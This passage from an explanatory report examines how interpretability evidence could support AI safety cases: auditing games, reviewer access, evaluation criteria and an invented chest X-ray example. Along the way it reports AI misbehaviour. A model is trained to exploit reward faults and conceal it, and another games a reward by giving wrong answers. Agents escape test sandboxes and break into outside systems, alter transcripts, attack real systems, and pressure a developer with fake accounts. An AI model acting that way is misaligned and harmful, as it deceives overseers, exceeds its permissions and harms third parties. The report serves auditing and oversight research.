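Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help auditors find a planted flaw. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 based on the 2025 auditing game described earlier. The model was first trained on fictional research listing 52 faults in how training scores answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these faults and conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about the faults and was exploiting them.

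Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This improves on earlier audits, in which auditors needed the training data to find the motive. But when the agent could search only the pretraining text that contained the fictional research, searching worked well and NLAs gave no benefit. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test.

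The success rate is so low that a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no flaw. If a method catches 15% of flawed models and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to 8.6%. The test was stricter than most, since an agent could find several of the odd behaviours and still fail for not identifying their common cause.

Parts of the set-up also favoured the method. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these scoring faults. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual faults but not the general concept. A company looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have stated facts that were stored in its own parameters but absent from the activation. An auditor can use such a lead whatever its source, but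 a developer would have to determine whether the information came from the activation before making a claim about the activation in a safety case.

The chat assistant's secret phrase could be especially hard to find this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put a hidden trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it in the activations. NLAs are also too slow for continuous monitoring, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. The researchers think it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

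### What has changed the risk ratings

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers severe undiscovered misalignment "unlikely given our alignment assessment", and supports this with the other arguments described earlier. Findings from activations can affect this conclusion through the alignment assessment. Among the limitations, Anthropic states that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

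Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment because of models' behaviour rather than internal evidence. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk as low, up from very low. It attributed the change, which the *Risk Report* had already discussed, to greater uncertainty after disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity tests.

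### Two research teams change their aims

Interpretability researchers once hoped to understand networks well enough to support much stronger claims. Two leading teams have since given priority to more immediate problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025 by eight members of Google DeepMind's team, including Nanda and Lewis Smith, describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now chooses problems that matter directly for safe AI development and suit its particular skills, and it measures progress with experiments. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes one of the team's reasons, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

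Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research.

Lindsey's reasons concern what developers need more than the failures of earlier methods. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also need to investigate what a model represented when it acted because of recent incidents, including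 attacks on real computer systems.

Both teams have stopped treating a full account of the network as their main goal. This shift suits monitoring claims, which don't require a full understanding of the network, better than absence claims. To show that the chat assistant has no secret phrase, the company needs something much closer to a full account.

Some researchers think that goal is becoming more realistic. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. With a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

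If this is right, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, and a safety case would no longer have to show that an SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. It would still have to show that the neurons' labels are valid and explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Developers also need safety arguments before release, because a model can cause harm during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

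*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the main requirements of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, which cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Under the guidelines, developers should check the training data and the systems that score answers, contain the model securely, and monitor it for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training should stop automatically. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case should write a dissenting report, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run.

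None of these requirements specifically calls for evidence from activations. A developer could use a probe as one of the monitors, but could also monitor only the model's actions and written reasoning. For investigations, OpenAI recommends experiments that remove or resample parts of the process to find out how the misbehaviour arose. A developer could find the cause this way without interpreting any of the model's internal features.

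### Who can check the findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they can't check a finding about Claude without Claude's activations. Even purely behavioural results can be hard to reproduce. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers report that this result appears impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

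An outside review does little to support such findings if the reviewers see only the company's account of them, as was the case in METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's *Risk Report*. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

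Reviewers have had more access in other cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the case for Opus 4.6, drew on an unredacted version of the company's report and other materials. Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data for a study, published in November 2026, of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it. The same terms would suit a review of internal evidence, but the reviewers would also need to choose their own test inputs and either run the experiments themselves or watch the company run them.

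Sometimes even the developer can't query the model involved in an incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry points out that their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. Neither report therefore offers evidence from the model's activations for others to check, though someone at OpenAI may have examined them.

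In one incident Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the original transcript so that others could build on the analysis. Anyone with access to the model can try further edits, but testing how the model represented the simulation requires access to its activations.

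A disagreement between Anthropic and AISI shows why this access matters. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have recognised the test. AISI could investigate by repeating the exercise while suppressing the newer models' features associated with tests, then suppressing unrelated features as a control. It would need the models' weights or Anthropic's help.

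## Criteria that interpretability evidence must meet

Developers choose which findings about a model's internals to publish, so reviewers need a standard for judging them. The law doesn't supply one yet. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), reviewers can check compliance with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, using tests of behaviour alone. On the paper's reading, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires information from outside the model, such as documents about its development, and SB-53, California's law on frontier AI, requires some access to the internals when the claim concerns catastrophic capabilities. A reviewer with that access would still have to decide how good a finding about the internals has to be.

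### Eight requirements for an audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets eight requirements that follow the course of an audit. Domain experts, such as doctors for a diagnostic network, define the safety property. Technical auditors find the circuits responsible for it and confirm their role by experiment. They then explain the circuits in the experts' own terms and estimate how much the explanation covers. If the developer corrects the network as a result, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

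According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements. They can't find circuits automatically in large networks, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into the experts' concepts while stating how much of the network's behavior the explanation covers. Leaving out the coverage could mislead the experts. For example, a network might look for cloudy patches in the lungs in only 60% of the cases where it detects pneumonia. If auditors described this method to a doctor without mentioning the 60%, the doctor would probably assume that the network used it in all of them.

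Corrections need their own checks because a fix may not last and may have side effects. If the maker of a chat assistant found a secret phrase and disabled the features that respond to it, later fine-tuning might restore the response. Disabling those features might also make the assistant refuse harmless chemistry questions.

### Five dimensions and a protocol

Barez and colleagues set a standard for interpretability methods, which researchers now test with incompatible measures, often on examples chosen because the method does well on them. Each of their five dimensions comes with formulas. For causal validity, let $M$ measure a behaviour and $S$ be the set of features that supposedly causes it. Then

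$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the chat assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests, but only 36% after researchers ablate a set of features. The necessity score is $1 - 36/90 = 0.6$. If the assistant refuses 45% when researchers leave those features intact and hold everything else at reference values, the sufficiency score is $45/90 = 0.5$.

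A third score, specificity, is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. The ablation lowered refusals by 54 percentage points. If it also lowered the scores on two control tasks by 3 points each, specificity is $54/60 = 0.9$. Adding a third control task whose score falls by 30 points would reduce specificity to $54/90 = 0.6$, so the score depends heavily on which controls the researchers pick.

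Attribution faithfulness concerns methods that estimate a feature's importance without changing it. Anthropic's use of gradients to pick out features in Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Barez and colleagues would check such estimates against the measured effects of interventions. To measure stability under rewording, they compare a feature's effect $s$ across paraphrases of the same prompt:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

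The score is 1 if a feature's effect is the same on every paraphrase. A feature whose effect is 0.5 on half of the paraphrases and 0.1 on the others scores 0.69. Human interpretability is measured by how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it.

Completeness includes coverage, the share of inputs on which the identified features have a meaningful effect. Researchers can calculate coverage only for a behaviour they have already named and can produce with a set of prompts, so it can't support the claim that the chat assistant has no secret phrase.

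Under the protocol, researchers first specify the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or probes, and run the method several times with different seeds and settings. They measure all five dimensions and report every result, including failures. Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience. They also warn that the full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

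### What safety engineers would add

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024, including the work of Buhl and colleagues, with practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their record in those industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI safety cases keep the methods behind that record.

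AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong, so they lack evidence from the rest of the system's life. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its test results are only part of the argument. Safety engineers therefore start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired.

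Engineers also list hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and remove or reduce the risks they can. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK, that risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further would take effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1% in their tests, and someone at the developer would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

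Engineers use the hazards to derive specific safety requirements for each part of the system. A developer using an SAE feature as an alarm for requests about nerve agents, for example, would work out how many of those requests the alarm has to catch for the remaining risk to be acceptable. The developer would then test whether the alarm meets that requirement, rather than only report that the feature detects such requests. Established industries have standards to guide this work, such as ISO 26262 for cars, which sets stricter requirements for more dangerous failures. Frontier AI has no equivalent, though Feakins and colleagues see the capability levels in developers' safety policies as a possible start.

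They also found a published AI safety case that cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. This mistake is especially easy to make with interpretability findings, because a label such as "deception" seems to need no explanation.

### Where the proposals agree and what they leave out

All three proposals require someone to define the property or hazard before testing begins, and none treats a plausible explanation as sufficient. They differ on who has authority. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* has domain experts define safety. Barez and colleagues let the method's user set the success criteria. Feakins and colleagues want a named owner for each risk and consider the choice of hazards an open question for regulators.

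The proposals also have different strengths. Barez and colleagues have by far the most exact measurements but say little about what a developer should do with them. Feakins and colleagues explain how evidence should fit into a safety case but barely discuss how to judge evidence from activations. Combining the two proposals would work better than choosing one.

None of the three proposals makes sensitivity a separate requirement, although absence claims depend on it. They also don't match their requirements to kinds of claim. Barez and colleagues set different priorities for SAEs, circuits, probes and steering, but a reviewer needs to know what evidence to require for a presence, reliance, absence or monitoring claim, whichever method the developer used.

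### A combined list

The table combines the three proposals, adds sensitivity, and matches each criterion to the claims that need it.

| Criterion | What to measure | Claims that need it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined claim | Whether the developer recorded the hazard, inputs and pass mark before testing | All | Yes or no |
| Predictive faithfulness | How often the replacement and the original decide differently on the claim's own inputs | Absence; reliance if argued from the replacement | None agreed |
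| Input robustness | How often harmless changes to the input alter the finding | Reliance, absence, monitoring | None agreed |
| Stability | Whether a new extraction leads to the same conclusion | Absence; presence and reliance if they depend on particular features | Similarity of 0.7 is common for matching two features; none for how many must match |
| Label validity | Precision and recall, at the concept's frequency in use | Presence, reliance, absence; monitoring unless tested as an alarm | None agreed |
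| Causal relevance | Effect of an intervention on the output, compared with a control | Reliance, absence | None agreed |
| Coverage | How much relevant information lies outside the features studied | Reliance, absence, monitoring | None agreed |
| Sensitivity | Share of known flaws the method finds, and its false-alarm rate | Absence, monitoring, claims of non-reliance | Derived from the acceptable risk |
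| Validity after change | The other criteria again, after updates or new conditions of use | All | None agreed |
| Outside check | Whether reviewers get the same result on inputs they choose | All | None agreed |

Developers can often derive a pass mark from the hazard, as safety engineers do, so the lack of agreed thresholds matters less. A universal threshold for predictive faithfulness, for example, would be too strict for some claims and too lax for others. The table has no separate row for human interpretability. Reviewers need to understand an explanation to check it, but an explanation that helps them predict typical outputs may still omit the dangerous ones.

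### An invented example: chest X-rays

A company wants to sell a hospital a network that flags chest X-rays as urgent if they seem to show pneumonia. The company, the hospital and all the results below are invented. Nurses take portable scanners to patients too ill to leave their beds, so 40% of the portable images in the training data showed pneumonia, compared with 10% of those from fixed scanners. A network could reduce its training error by recognising the type of scanner. It might then fail to flag a patient with pneumonia who had walked to a fixed scanner. The company claims that its network does not rely on the type of scanner.

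**Defined claim.** The hospital's radiologists set the pass mark before testing. The test must show, with 95% confidence, that removing scanner-type information from the network's activations changes the urgent flag on at most 1% of adult images from the hospital's four scanners. The hospital takes 20,000 such images a year, so the pass mark allows up to 200 changed flags a year. A radiologist reads every image within a day regardless of its flag, and the medical director accepts the risk of that delay.

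**Label validity and input robustness.** The company trains an SAE and finds 12 features that respond to scanner type. Every image file records its scanner, so the company can check the feature labels against these records. Together the features identify portable scanners with 98% precision and 96% recall. Slight cropping or a change in brightness changes their classification of 2% of images. The evidence meets both criteria.

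**Causal relevance.** The company sets the 12 features to their average values in 2,000 test images. Half the images come from each type of scanner, and both halves have the same mix of illnesses so that signs of illness don't reveal the scanner. Six flags (0.3%) change, which seems a clear pass.

**Coverage.** A new classifier trained on the altered activations can still identify the scanner 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 12 features captured only part of the information, so the first result is weak evidence. The company removes more directions until new classifiers, including a small neural network, do no better than 51%. It repeats this at several layers, in case the network uses the information early and then discards it. At the worst layer, 11 of the 2,000 flags change. Removing the same number of random directions changes seven, so part of the effect may come from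 disturbing the network. Even if all 11 changes count, the true rate is below about 0.9% with 95% confidence, and the company narrowly passes.

**Stability.** Four more SAEs reproduce only eight of the 12 features. But when the company repeats the whole procedure with each SAE, between eight and 11 flags change. The claim is about scanner information, not particular features, so the company passes this criterion.

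The claim doesn't need to meet the **predictive faithfulness** criterion because the company made every intervention on the original network. The network and its replacement disagree on 0.6% of flags.

**Sensitivity.** The company trains 20 copies of the network on images in which nearly all the pneumonia cases came from portable scanners. All 20 fail its test, as they should. Two of 20 copies trained on balanced data also fail. A false alarm would take up some of the company's time but would not endanger patients.

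Interpretability evidence needs an outside check, and it may not remain valid after the system changes. The hospital's physicist repeats the test on 500 images of her own choosing, and three flags change. The result applies to one version of the network and four scanners, so someone has to repeat the test if the hospital buys a fifth scanner or the company updates the network. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often doesn't control updates to the model inside it, so the hospital's contract should require notice of any update.

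The claim passes, within those limits. Behavioural evidence alone would have been weaker. The hospital has 150 pairs of images from patients who needed both types of scan within an hour, and the flag differed in two pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. To show a rate below 1%, the hospital would need around 300 pairs with no differences, and it can't expose patients to extra radiation to get them. But the intervention works on any image the hospital already has.

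### The same network and an absence claim

Suppose the company goes further and claims that its network relies on no shortcuts. The radiologists can name some shortcuts, such as chest drains, text printed on the image and the patient's posture, but they can't list them all. The claim therefore fails the first criterion unless someone can define "shortcut" in a way that auditors can apply to every feature.

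The company also has to search the whole dictionary, so earlier results that were harmless now weaken its case. The replacement's 0.6% disagreement means that on 120 images a year, the network's decision depends on something the SAE reconstructs badly. A shortcut might appear in only one of the five SAEs, or in none. The company can't train a classifier to look for leftover information about a shortcut nobody has identified.

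To measure sensitivity, the company plants a different shortcut in each of 20 copies and gives them to a team that doesn't know what to look for. The team finds 12 of the shortcuts and raises false alarms on two of 20 clean copies. If the hospital thought there was a 30% chance of an unknown shortcut before the search, a clean result leaves

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = 16\%.$$

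The evidence does not show that the network has no shortcuts. The company could instead test for each shortcut the radiologists can name, as it did for the scanner. It could then report separately that its search detected 12 of 20 planted shortcuts and none in the real network. The hospital can use that result, as long as nobody presents it as proof that none exist.

### Whether pass marks invite gaming

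A company that must reach a certain number to sell its product will look for the easiest way to reach it. The X-ray company could train its network so that classifiers can't identify the scanner. The network might still keep information about the scanner in a form that those classifiers miss, which would make the coverage result look excellent.

Requiring all the relevant criteria together makes this harder. An SAE with a frozen random decoder would pass on stability but reconstruct the activations poorly, and one that activates the same features on every input would pass on robustness but fail on label validity. Reviewers can also keep some tests secret. They could use their own classifiers on the X-ray network and, among the known flaws, include copies of the network trained to hide the scanner information. The 150 pairs of images would provide a further check, because a network trained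 to hide information from a classifier could still treat a patient's two images differently.

What the pass mark measures also matters. A rule that 80% of features must be stable gives a company an incentive to adjust its SAE, which could raise the number without making the network any safer. A limit on changed flags is closer to the harm the hospital wants to prevent.

Abandoning pass marks would probably make matters worse, since a developer that judges its evidence only after seeing it can always decide that the evidence is good enough. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* notes a related danger, that people who must argue that a system is safe may reason towards the answer they want. In the same discussion, Joshua Clymer, who has written about safety cases for AI, expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking, for example because writing one forces researchers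 to consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Both points seem right, and they support setting the pass mark in advance and having someone outside the team argue the opposite case, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs propose.

### Whether safety engineering applies at all

A highly capable AI system would raise difficulties that the X-ray example does not. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because attempts to do so immediately run into hard scientific problems. These problems belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

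According to Long, engineers settle three things early. They draw a boundary around the system, which must include everything they are responsible for and exclude what they can't control. They specify the conditions in which the system will operate. They also usually limit the harms they consider to those from intended use, leaving out deliberate misuse.

The X-ray network is easy to describe. The system is the network and the software around it, its operating conditions are four scanners and adult patients, and nobody has much reason to attack it. A general-purpose AI agent is much harder to describe. If it writes a program and leaves it running on another company's server, it is unclear whether that program is part of the system. Its operating conditions include almost anything people might type, and some of the worst hazards come from misuse. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers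 have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate.

A developer might claim that its model has no goal of gaining power. To check whether a feature labeled as that goal represents it, auditors would need examples that do and don't involve the goal. To choose those examples, they would need a definition of "goal" that applies to activations. Without one, they couldn't verify the label, even if the feature met the criteria for stability and predictive faithfulness.

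One reply is that many useful claims don't depend on these problems. The company behind the chat assistant doesn't have to settle what a goal is to measure how often an alarm catches requests for help with a nerve agent. Feakins and colleagues would add that developers can still list hazards, record what they did about each one and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. They concede that formal methods and many quantitative ones will be hard to apply to general-purpose networks, but think that other techniques will transfer.

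These replies don't answer the objection to the strongest claims. If Long is right, a developer can't yet make a sound safety case that a highly capable model has no dangerous goals, however carefully it follows the list. But the developer would discover the problem at the first criterion, which requires it to write down what would count as such a goal. Until researchers can answer that question, the developer would have to rely on narrower claims about what the model can do, what it has access to and which actions its monitors catch.
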